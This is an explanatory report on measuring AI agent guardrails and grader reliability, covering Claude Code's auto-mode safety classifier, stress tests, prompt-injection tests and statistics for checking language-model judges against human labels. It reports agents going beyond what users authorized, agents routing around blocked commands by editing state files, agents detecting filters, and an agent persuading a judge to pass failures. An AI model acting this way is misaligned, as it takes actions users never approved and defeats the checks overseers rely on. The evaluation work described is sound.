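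What an agent attempts under a guardrail is still an imperfect guide to what it would do without one. In two of the five steps that Dhuri logged, the agent listed the computer's running processes, which revealed that a filter was on. An agent that knows about a guardrail may try less, or try more freely because it expects to be stopped.

The number of blocked calls can also overstate how much harm a guardrail prevented. An agent that retries the same forbidden refund four times produces four blocks, but without the guardrail it would have issued the refund once. In Sankar and colleagues' bare-notice condition, the 983 blocked calls corresponded to 620 distinct actions. Many blocked calls were also malformed or aimed at tools the agent did not have, so they might have failed anyway. The number of harmful actions in the unguarded runs is a better measure of what the guardrail prevented, and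 the agent's own behavior is better measured by the number of runs with at least one serious attempt.

### When one violation should disqualify a run

Averaging lets good work pay for a serious violation. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose a different rule for language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. A proposed action has to pass five checks: whether the record is complete, whether the evidence is valid, whether the model understood the hazard, whether the action is within its authority and the plant's procedures, and whether the physical consequences are acceptable. If any check fails, the action receives no overall score. Otherwise the score is

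A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

where s₁ to s₅ rate the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the action's admissibility, its consequences and its usefulness, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses a cooling fault and recommends an effective repair that it has no authority to order. With full marks for everything except admissibility, the formula alone would give 0.80. Under the rule, the action is ineligible and the 0.80 never appears.

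Misra and colleagues give ineligible actions "no score" instead of zero to keep them out of the ranking. If an agent's worst runs drop out, the average of the remaining ones can make a reckless agent look excellent, so any report has to give the share of disqualified runs first. A single false alarm in the violation check also removes a run's whole score. The rule therefore suits serious violations that are easy to establish, such as a forbidden refund in the database, better than lapses of tone. Misra and colleagues have published no model results, so the effect on real rankings is unknown.

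When a guardrail is on, the evaluator must also decide whether a blocked attempt disqualifies the run. An airline deciding whether to deploy the guarded system cares mainly about refunds that went through. A developer comparing models, or planning to use one without that guardrail, should count blocked attempts too.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented guardrail in a widely used product is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. Auto mode uses a language model to classify each action instead of asking the user to approve it.

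Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The original classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own messages so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the chosen design is that if the agent cancels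 a job that the user never named, the classifier's input does not show whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

The check has two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs yes or no as a single token and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user, or stops if no user is present.

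Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first held 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second held 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic found these cases because an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The third held 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | False blocks on real calls | Misses on real overreaching actions | Misses on artificial data theft |
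|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, and it can release them. This means it can only reduce false blocks and add misses. For every 10,000 permitted calls, the filter flags about 850, and the second stage releases about 810 of them.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Changes to the prompt that fixed this had drawbacks that outweighed the benefits. Anthropic recommends auto mode as a replacement for running with no checks, but not for careful human review of important systems.

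### What these rates mean in use

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions. Anthropic does not say how many of these were missed, but 9 of 52 is 17.3%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% (Wilson method). The interval accounts only for chance, not for overreaching actions that nobody noticed. Those actions could not enter the set, and a classifier might also find them harder to detect.

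A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but it applies to every call. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 permitted calls is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

In practice, false blocks probably cluster, since an agent that has one command blocked may try a similar one. The same average number of false blocks would then be concentrated in fewer sessions, so any one session would be less likely to have one. The fast filter alone would cause about 17 false blocks in those 200 calls, close to the limit of 20 at which Claude Code hands control to the user. This explains why Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

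How far a user can trust an individual block depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are dangerous and the classifier stops 83 of them. It also stops 0.4% of the 99,900 permitted calls, or about 400. The share of blocks that are correct is therefore

83 / (83 + 400) ≈ 17%

The match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence. With the same two error rates, the share changes greatly with the frequency of danger:

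| Dangerous calls | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2% |

The one-in-1,000 figure is an illustration, because Anthropic has not published the real frequency. A test set with equal numbers of permitted and forbidden actions would make the blocks look far more reliable, because at these error rates more than 99% of them would be correct. A guardrail can be worth using even when false blocks outnumber correct ones, if each false block causes a retry and each correct one prevents the loss of a production database. But people who see mostly false alarms may learn to override them.

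### The classifier against human reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if the tester approved it.

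The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they worked, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

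The experiment is good evidence that people approve requests out of habit, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the experiment is weak evidence of how reviewers behave when they expect trouble. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", while the 52 real cases often turned on how much the user had agreed to. That may be why the classifier missed 11% of the commands in the experiment and 17% of the real cases. Most importantly, Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the testers or the classifier, even though a reviewer who refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands.

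Evidence from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

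Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, some of which Anthropic had seen while making the changes. On the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

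Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no permission checks. The classifier had almost nothing to stop, so the zero mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, so a guardrail had more to block. Their success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

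### A stress test with 81% misses

An independent test in April 2026 found a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete old code branches or clean up stored files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact targets or the risk unclear. An answer key listed what the agent was authorized to change, and 81.0% of the unauthorized changes went through (95% interval 73.8 to 87.4%).

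Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never checked. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a classifier check. When the expected command was missing, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. In the file-cleanup tasks, where this was most common, the miss rate was 92.9%.

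This gap in coverage explains only a small part of the difference, because the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized changes among the 160 actions it did check. The choice of cases probably matters more. Somebody had already thought Anthropic's 52 actions went too far, while Ji and colleagues designed their requests to make the limits of the user's permission hard to judge. The classifier often flagged a command that deleted many branches at once, but rarely one that deleted a single named branch belonging to somebody else. To catch the second kind, it would have needed to know who owned the branch, and Anthropic had removed the tool results that contained this information.

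The classifier also blocked authorized actions much more often than in Anthropic's test, stopping 31.9% of those it checked. It often blocked legitimate restarts of production services, and agents then retried the commands one by one, which added to the number of false blocks. When the stakes were higher, the classifier blocked more authorized actions but still did not reliably stop unauthorized ones.

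Neither miss rate describes auto mode in general. The 17% comes from a small set of overreaching actions that people noticed Anthropic employees' agents taking. The 81% comes from artificial tasks built around a known difficulty, with one model and one run per request, and Ji and colleagues warn against applying it to ordinary use. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, partly by giving it some of the repository information it lacked.

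The verdict can also depend on where a tester puts the instruction to take an action. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defenses for agents, had to test auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic does not offer the classifier separately. The researchers put each test call in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent would propose it. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, as expected of a classifier that treats the user's words as authorization. The agent never proposed some of the calls, so auto mode's score covers fewer cases than the other defenses' scores.

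## Checking a grader against human labels

Measuring a grader's error rates requires someone to decide which runs succeeded, just as measuring a guardrail's error rates requires someone to decide which actions were permitted. Evaluators can then compare the grader's verdicts with these human labels on a sample of runs. Without this check, an agent with a 40% pass rate might succeed in far fewer than 40% of its runs, and nobody would know. The check also works for unit tests and state checks, but it matters most for language-model judges, because their errors are hard to predict from the rubric.

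### Collecting the labels

The evaluator should first choose runs from every agent that the judge will score and from many tasks, with plenty of both successes and failures. A sample of easy tasks may contain only five failures. If the judge passes one of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-pass rate is about 4% to 62%. If it passes 22 of 100 failures, the interval is about 15% to 31%.

Labeling equal numbers of runs that the judge passed and failed distorts the judge's measured error rates. An evaluator might do this to get a balance of successes and failures, since nobody knows before labeling which runs succeeded. Suppose a judge passes 86% of successes and 22% of failures, and an agent succeeds in 50 of 1,000 runs. The judge passes 252 runs (43 successes and 209 failures) and fails 748. If the evaluator labels 100 runs from each group, the sample will contain about 18 successes,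 of which the judge passed 17, and 182 failures, of which it passed 83. The judge would then appear to pass 94% of successes and 46% of failures. Weighting each labeled run by the number of runs it represents removes the distortion. Alternatively, the evaluator can draw runs at random from agents of different ability, which usually yields enough successes and failures.

The labeling guide defines success, lists the evidence that counts and sets rules for foreseeable hard cases. In the forbidden-refund task, for example, it has to specify whether an agent passes if it refuses the refund but gives the wrong reason. The guide also determines how strict the standard is. METR's maintainers rejected patches that would pass under a guide that only required fixing the bug. Two people can test the guide by labeling a small batch of runs, then revise it wherever they disagree about what it means.

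At least two people then label every run independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. Someone who sees the verdict first may accept it, which raises agreement without making the judge more accurate. Hiding the agent's name helps keep labelers from favoring well-known models. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how well defined the task is. If two experts disagree on 15% of the runs, a judge that disagrees with each of them on 15% may be grading as well as they do.

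The labelers can settle disagreements by discussion, by majority vote or by asking another expert. Discussion catches oversights, such as a refund that one person missed, but the more senior person may win the argument regardless of the evidence. The evaluator should therefore calculate the labelers' agreement from their original labels, and record runs that remain unclear as unclear.

The evaluator can use some of the labeled runs to improve the rubric or choose between judges. The rest form a test set, which the evaluator uses only after settling on a judge. If someone tries ten rubrics and reports the best result on the runs used to compare them, that result is partly luck. All runs of a given task should go in the same set, since a rubric tuned to one run of a task will probably do well on the others.

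The evaluator has to repeat the check when the judge, the rubric or the agents change, but doesn't always need new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that a new judge can grade the runs that people have already labeled. The evaluator can also reuse the labels with a new rubric, unless the rubric changes what counts as a success. A new agent requires more labeling, because it may fail in ways that the labeled runs don't contain.

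### Measuring agreement

Suppose people have labeled 200 runs, half of them successes:

| Human label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Failure | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The usual measures follow from these four counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of all runs where the judge matches the human label | (86 + 78) / 200 | 82% |
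| Precision | Share of the judge's passes that are real successes | 86 / 108 | 80% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of real successes that the judge passes | 86 / 100 | 86% |
| Specificity | Share of real failures that the judge fails | 78 / 100 | 78% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 86 / (2 × 86 + 22 + 14) | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) | 0.64 |

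Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The people pass 50% of the runs and the judge passes 54%. If both gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would both pass 27% of the runs and both fail 23%, so they would agree on 50%. They actually agree on 82%, which is 32 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

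F1 leaves out the failures that the judge correctly identifies. A judge that passed all 200 runs would have an F1 of 0.67 but a kappa of 0.

Most of these figures depend on the agent's success rate, just as the share of correct blocks depends on how common dangerous calls are. For the earlier agent that succeeds in 50 of 1,000 runs, the same sensitivity and specificity give raw agreement of 78%, which is only slightly lower, but precision falls to 17%, F1 to 0.28 and kappa to 0.22. A kappa from a balanced sample is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a pass on a very hard benchmark. Publishing the four counts lets readers recalculate the measures for other success rates.

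### What published agreement figures measure

Three 2026 benchmarks checked their judges against people in different ways, and the differences affect what their figures mean.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) presents an Apple benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps using images from a simulated user. To check the benchmark's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three experts each labeled the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent setups, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Pairs of experts agreed on an average of 89.3% of the runs (kappa 0.78), which implies that the three split on 16 runs. A majority vote settled the splits. The judge agreed with the majority on 86% of the runs (kappa 0.71).

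The experts used the same information as the judge: its instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a record of the database changes. Any disagreement therefore comes from how they and the judge interpreted that evidence. This tests the judge fairly but cannot reveal faults in the evidence itself. If the criteria omit one of the user's requirements, the experts and the judge may all pass a run that violates it. Finding such errors requires labelers who start from the user's original request and can inspect the whole environment.

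The judge agreed with the experts on 86% of the runs and was usually stricter than they were when it disagreed. It passed only 2 of the 56 runs that they had failed, but it failed 12 of the 44 that they had passed. An open model, Qwen 3.5-397B, had a slightly higher kappa of 0.74 but was more lenient, passing about 18% of the failures and failing about 7% of the successes. Ma and colleagues preferred the stricter judge. They chose it partly for its agreement with the experts, so the 86% may be slightly too high if they used the same runs to choose it.

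Ma and colleagues also checked a second judge, which assesses whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. One person labeled 100 of these runs and found the user's behavior acceptable in 90. The judge agreed with 77% of the labels, whereas approving every run would have produced 90% agreement. Its kappa was 0.14. It caught four of the ten bad simulations and wrongly flagged 17 good ones. They report that removing the flagged runs does not change the ranking of agents, but this is only weak reassurance because the judge missed six of the ten bad simulations in the labeled sample.

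*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated phone and have to work out what its owner wants, either from past activity or by asking. The judge agreed with the human label on 97.0% of runs, with a kappa of 0.94. However, two people each labeled a different set of 50 runs, so no run had two human labels. This covers twice as many runs as having both people label the same ones, for the same effort, but it doesn't measure how often people agree with each other. If one annotator was more lenient, or misread the guide in the same way as the judge, the agreement figure would not show it. Nor can anyone tell whether the three disagreements were the judge's mistakes or the annotators'.

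Agreement rates also depend on whether evaluators count agreement per criterion or per run. Ning and colleagues report 95.7% agreement on individual rubric criteria, with about five criteria per task on average. If disagreements were independent, the judge and the annotator would agree on every criterion in only about 80% of runs, but they agreed on the overall verdict far more often. Disagreements can cluster in a few runs, and many do not change the verdict because the run has already failed another criterion. A judge can therefore have high agreement with annotators on whole runs and still be less reliable at identifying why runs failed.

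Ning and colleagues checked the simulated user separately by reading all 89 of its answers to four agents' questions. They accepted 86. Of the other three, two were based on incorrect facts and one volunteered a reservation time that the agent had not asked for. This check is more direct than labeling whole conversations, and it shows what kinds of mistakes the simulated user makes.

The way a study counts unclear cases also affects how well a judge appears to agree with people. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) split each task into subgoals, such as canceling a particular reservation, and asked people to label each one a success, a failure or ambiguous. They counted every ambiguous label as agreement with the judge, which can only raise raw agreement and gives the judge credit for the cases that people found hardest.

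Kappa can depend heavily on how ambiguous cases are counted. Suppose the judge is right on 30 of 35 clear subgoals, and people call five more ambiguous. Kappa might be about 0.71 if the ambiguous cases are left out, 0.75 if they count as agreement, and 0.49 if they count as disagreement. Chong and colleagues do not report how many labels were ambiguous, so readers cannot calculate this range for their results.

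The kappas range from 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the agent and benchmark, but each is calculated from only 27 to 42 subgoals in nine or ten runs. The effective sample is even smaller because subgoals from the same run are related. For example, one wrong booking can affect several of them. The two lowest kappas, 0.60 and 0.71, come from the agent that ran on GPT-4.1, the same model as the judge. This is consistent with the judge being biased toward its own model's work, but the samples are too small to establish that.

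Chong and colleagues also read 32 conversations to check the simulated user. It omitted or violated its instructions in about one of 16 conversations when playing an expert and two of 16 when playing a novice.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct the pass rate with simple algebra. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a 1978 formula that medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

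Let t be the agent's true success rate. The judge's passes come from two sources. It passes successes at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and it passes failures at a rate of 1 − specificity. The observed pass rate is therefore

observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge in the worked table, an observed rate of 40% becomes

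(0.40 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.78 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.64 ≈ 28%

The error is worst for weak agents. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, the judge passes 86% of its successes and 22% of its failures, for a score of about 25%. An agent that never succeeds would still score 22%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true success rate of about 61%. Scores are too high below that rate and too low above it, because stronger agents have more successes for the judge to reject by mistake. The judge also understates differences between agents, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as only 6.4.

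The correction can also be large for real benchmarks. Based on Ma and colleagues' counts, their judge has a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 96%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best agent they tested, scored 48.8%, which the formula raises to about 65%. This calculation supports their description of their scores as a lower bound, but casts doubt on their conclusion that even the best model completes fewer than half of the tasks. The corrected figure depends on the judge having the same error rates for Opus as for the other agents in the labeled sample, and its 95% interval is about 50% to 81%.

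That interval is wide because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed pass rate over n automatically graded runs, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ successes, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ failures. The first term inside the square brackets is the ordinary sampling error of the pass rate. The other two come from the labeled sample.

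With 1,000 graded runs and the 200 labels in the worked table, the corrected estimate of 28% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 40% with a margin of 3 points, and that interval of 37 to 43% would exclude the corrected estimate. Having the judge grade more runs would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would be almost 10 points, because the judge's error rates would still be estimated from the same 200 labels.

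Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as it should. The interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few true rates where the bias was small.

They also show how to divide a limited number of labels between successes and failures. An evaluator labels a small pilot sample, estimates the two error rates, and then collects more labels for whichever outcome adds more uncertainty. In the worked example, their rule would assign about 131 of the 200 labels to failures, reducing the margin from 10.7 to 9.9 points. The evaluator still has to find those failures without using the judge's verdict to select them.

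*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews, which GPT-5.4 classified as similar or not. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate intervals, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the 82 scientific papers that the reviews covered and drawing new values for the two error rates. They resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. An agent evaluator with several runs per task should resample whole tasks for the same reason.

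The formula becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means the judge passes failures almost as often as successes. If the sum is 1.1, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten. The formula can also produce impossible results. With the judge in the worked table, an observed rate of 15% gives a true rate of −11%. A result that far below zero suggests that the judge's error rates are different for this agent, and reporting it as zero would hide that.

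### Prediction-powered inference

If people have already labeled 200 randomly chosen runs of an agent, the evaluator could ignore the judge and report the success rate from those labels. At a success rate of 28%, the margin of error would be about 6 points, compared with 11 points for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can give a better estimate than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of written answers.

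Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels, and it doesn't require calculating sensitivity or specificity. It estimates the average error in the judge's pass rate from the labeled runs and subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on the unlabeled runs. Suppose people pass 56 of the 200 labeled runs (28%) and the judge passes 80 of them (40%), so the judge's pass rate is 12 points too high. If the judge also passes 40% of 1,000 unlabeled runs, the estimate is 40 − 12 = 28%.

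A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabeled runs − judge's rate on labeled runs)

When λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and when λ is 1, the formula reduces to the basic method. If the judge had passed 43% of the unlabeled runs, the labeled runs would seem slightly harder than average, so PPI++ would raise the human rate of 28% by λ times 3 points. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human labels and on how many runs of each kind there are. For a poor judge, the best λ is near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

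Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the basic method always has a smaller variance than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. They also proved that for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be under their assumptions. Their variance formulas give these margins for the example, with 200 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled runs:

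| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate without correction | 40% | 3.0 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 28% | 9.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 28% | 6.7 points |
| Human labels alone | 28% | 6.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ (about 0.45) | 28% | 5.3 points |

The basic method does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because this judge is mediocre and the method gives its verdicts full weight. PPI++ does modestly better. Its estimate is as precise as one from human labels alone on about 280 runs, so the 1,000 automatic verdicts replace roughly 80 human ones.

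These results assume that the labeled runs are a random sample of the runs the evaluator wants to score. Lee and colleagues show what happens if they are not. Suppose the labels come from the worked table, where people passed 50% of the runs and the judge passed 54%. The judge's pass rate was only 4 points too high in that sample, so if the judge passed 40% of a new agent's runs, the basic method would lower that to 36%. The older correction by sensitivity and specificity would still give 28%, which is right if the judge's error rates have stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when people can label a random sample of each agent's runs. The older correction can reuse labels from other agents, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

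### When error rates differ between agents

A judge's error rates often differ between agents, as *Gaming the Judge* showed with its confident-sounding agent. Suppose agents A and B both succeed in 40% of their runs, and the judge passes 86% of both agents' successes. It passes 22% of A's failures but 32% of B's, because B describes its failures more persuasively. The judge therefore passes 47.6% of A's runs and 53.6% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the error rates measured on A, A's score becomes the correct 40%, but B's becomes 49%. B's spurious lead grows from 6 points to more than 9 because the correction divides by 0.64 (0.86 − 0.22), which magnifies differences caused by mismatched error rates along with real ones.

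Fiedler found a severe case in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers, and Mistral Large judged the results. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
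| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong answer more extreme, and nothing in its interval indicated a problem. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ identified the better model, but its interval excluded the true difference. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's. These were exam answers, so the figures do not carry over to agent runs, but the same algebra applies.

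Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model and comparing the results before sharing any labels. A low J is reason to doubt every estimate, and a clear difference in J is reason not to share error rates. Both occurred in biology. But a small difference does not prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included a tie.

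Using PPI++ with labels collected for another model does not avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that the estimate then stays unbiased only if λ is set to 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as the older correction. Checking whether the error rates match also requires labels for each model, so sharing labels saves less work than it first appears to. It saves work later, if a judge has proved stable across a set of agents and the evaluator tests those same agents again.

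Few published checks are large enough to compare a judge's error rates across agents. Ma and colleagues labeled 20 runs per agent, with an average of about nine successes and eleven failures. If the judge wrongly passed one of eleven failures for one agent and three of eleven for another, chance could easily explain the difference.

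## What comparisons with human graders have found

Five studies have compared language-model judges with people on runs by agents that use websites, phones, desktop computers and code repositories. Their headline figures differ widely. Better models account for some of the difference, but much of it comes from differences in how often the tested agents succeeded.

### Web agents in 2025

The first large comparison was *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (April 2025), in which Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks of web tasks, ranging from online shopping to business software. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and the judges ran on the same models plus GPT-4o mini. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current judges.

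Six experts labeled the runs and settled unclear cases by discussion. A second expert labeled the GPT-4o agent's runs on the WebArena benchmark and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. Nobody measured agreement on the other agents and benchmarks.

On the 1,106 runs in the test set, no judge reached a precision of 70%:

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
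| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The rules rejected almost half of the real successes, often because of wording. In one task, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence fails. The judges more often made the opposite mistake and passed failed attempts. For example, one judge passed an agent that had put a box of cereal in the cart when the user had asked it to buy the cereal.

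Lù and colleagues conclude that judges with such low precision cannot reliably assess agents. However, the agents' low success rates also lowered precision. The GPT-4o judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, where agents succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, but only 63.0% on the harder WorkArena++, where they succeeded in 52 of 348. The published figures imply that it wrongly passed a similar share of failed runs on both, about 7% on WorkArena and 6% on WorkArena++, but WorkArena++ had many more failed runs.

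Judges did far worse at detecting whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects. Only 7% to 14% of their positive answers were right. The GPT-4o judge found 92% of the runs that the experts had flagged, but only because it flagged most runs. The published rates imply that it flagged about 860 of the 1,106 runs, while the experts flagged about 72.

The rarity of side effects lowers precision, but it doesn't explain why the judge flagged three quarters of the runs that the experts considered clean. The wording may be part of the reason, since almost any extra click could have a side effect. The same judge was much better at detecting when an agent repeated actions without making progress, with 80% precision and 97% recall.

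### Phone agents in 2026

In August 2026, Wang, Gu and colleagues published a similar test for phone agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Their MobileJudgeBench has 931 runs covering 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. They adapted five judging methods from earlier benchmarks, added a simple one of their own, and ran each method on five models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

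| Method | What the judge receives | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge | Actions and up to 48 small screenshots | 84.9 to 90.9% |
| SPA-Bench | Every screenshot with taps marked, and detailed guidelines | 80.1 to 90.6% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, list of screen elements and summary of steps | 82.8 to 89.3% |
| AndroidArena | Text record of actions and screen elements | 79.0 to 88.2% |
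| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its screen elements | 76.4 to 83.8% |
| A3, essential states | Subgoals written by a model, checked against groups of screenshots | 78.1 to 83.7% |

The simple judge was the most accurate method on three of the five models and within 1.2 points of the best method on the other two. The judge model is instructed to grade the outcome, to accept a task completed partway through unless the agent later undid it, and to be neither too strict nor too lenient. The comparison is slightly unfair to SPA-Bench, which was run without its first stage, a step that needs hand-written notes for each task.

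The choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy, and the choice of model explained 21%. Without the two A3 methods, which were the weakest, method explained 11% and model 49%. An evaluator with a reasonable method may therefore gain more from a better model than from a more elaborate prompt, although leaving out the worst methods after seeing the results biases the analysis toward that conclusion.

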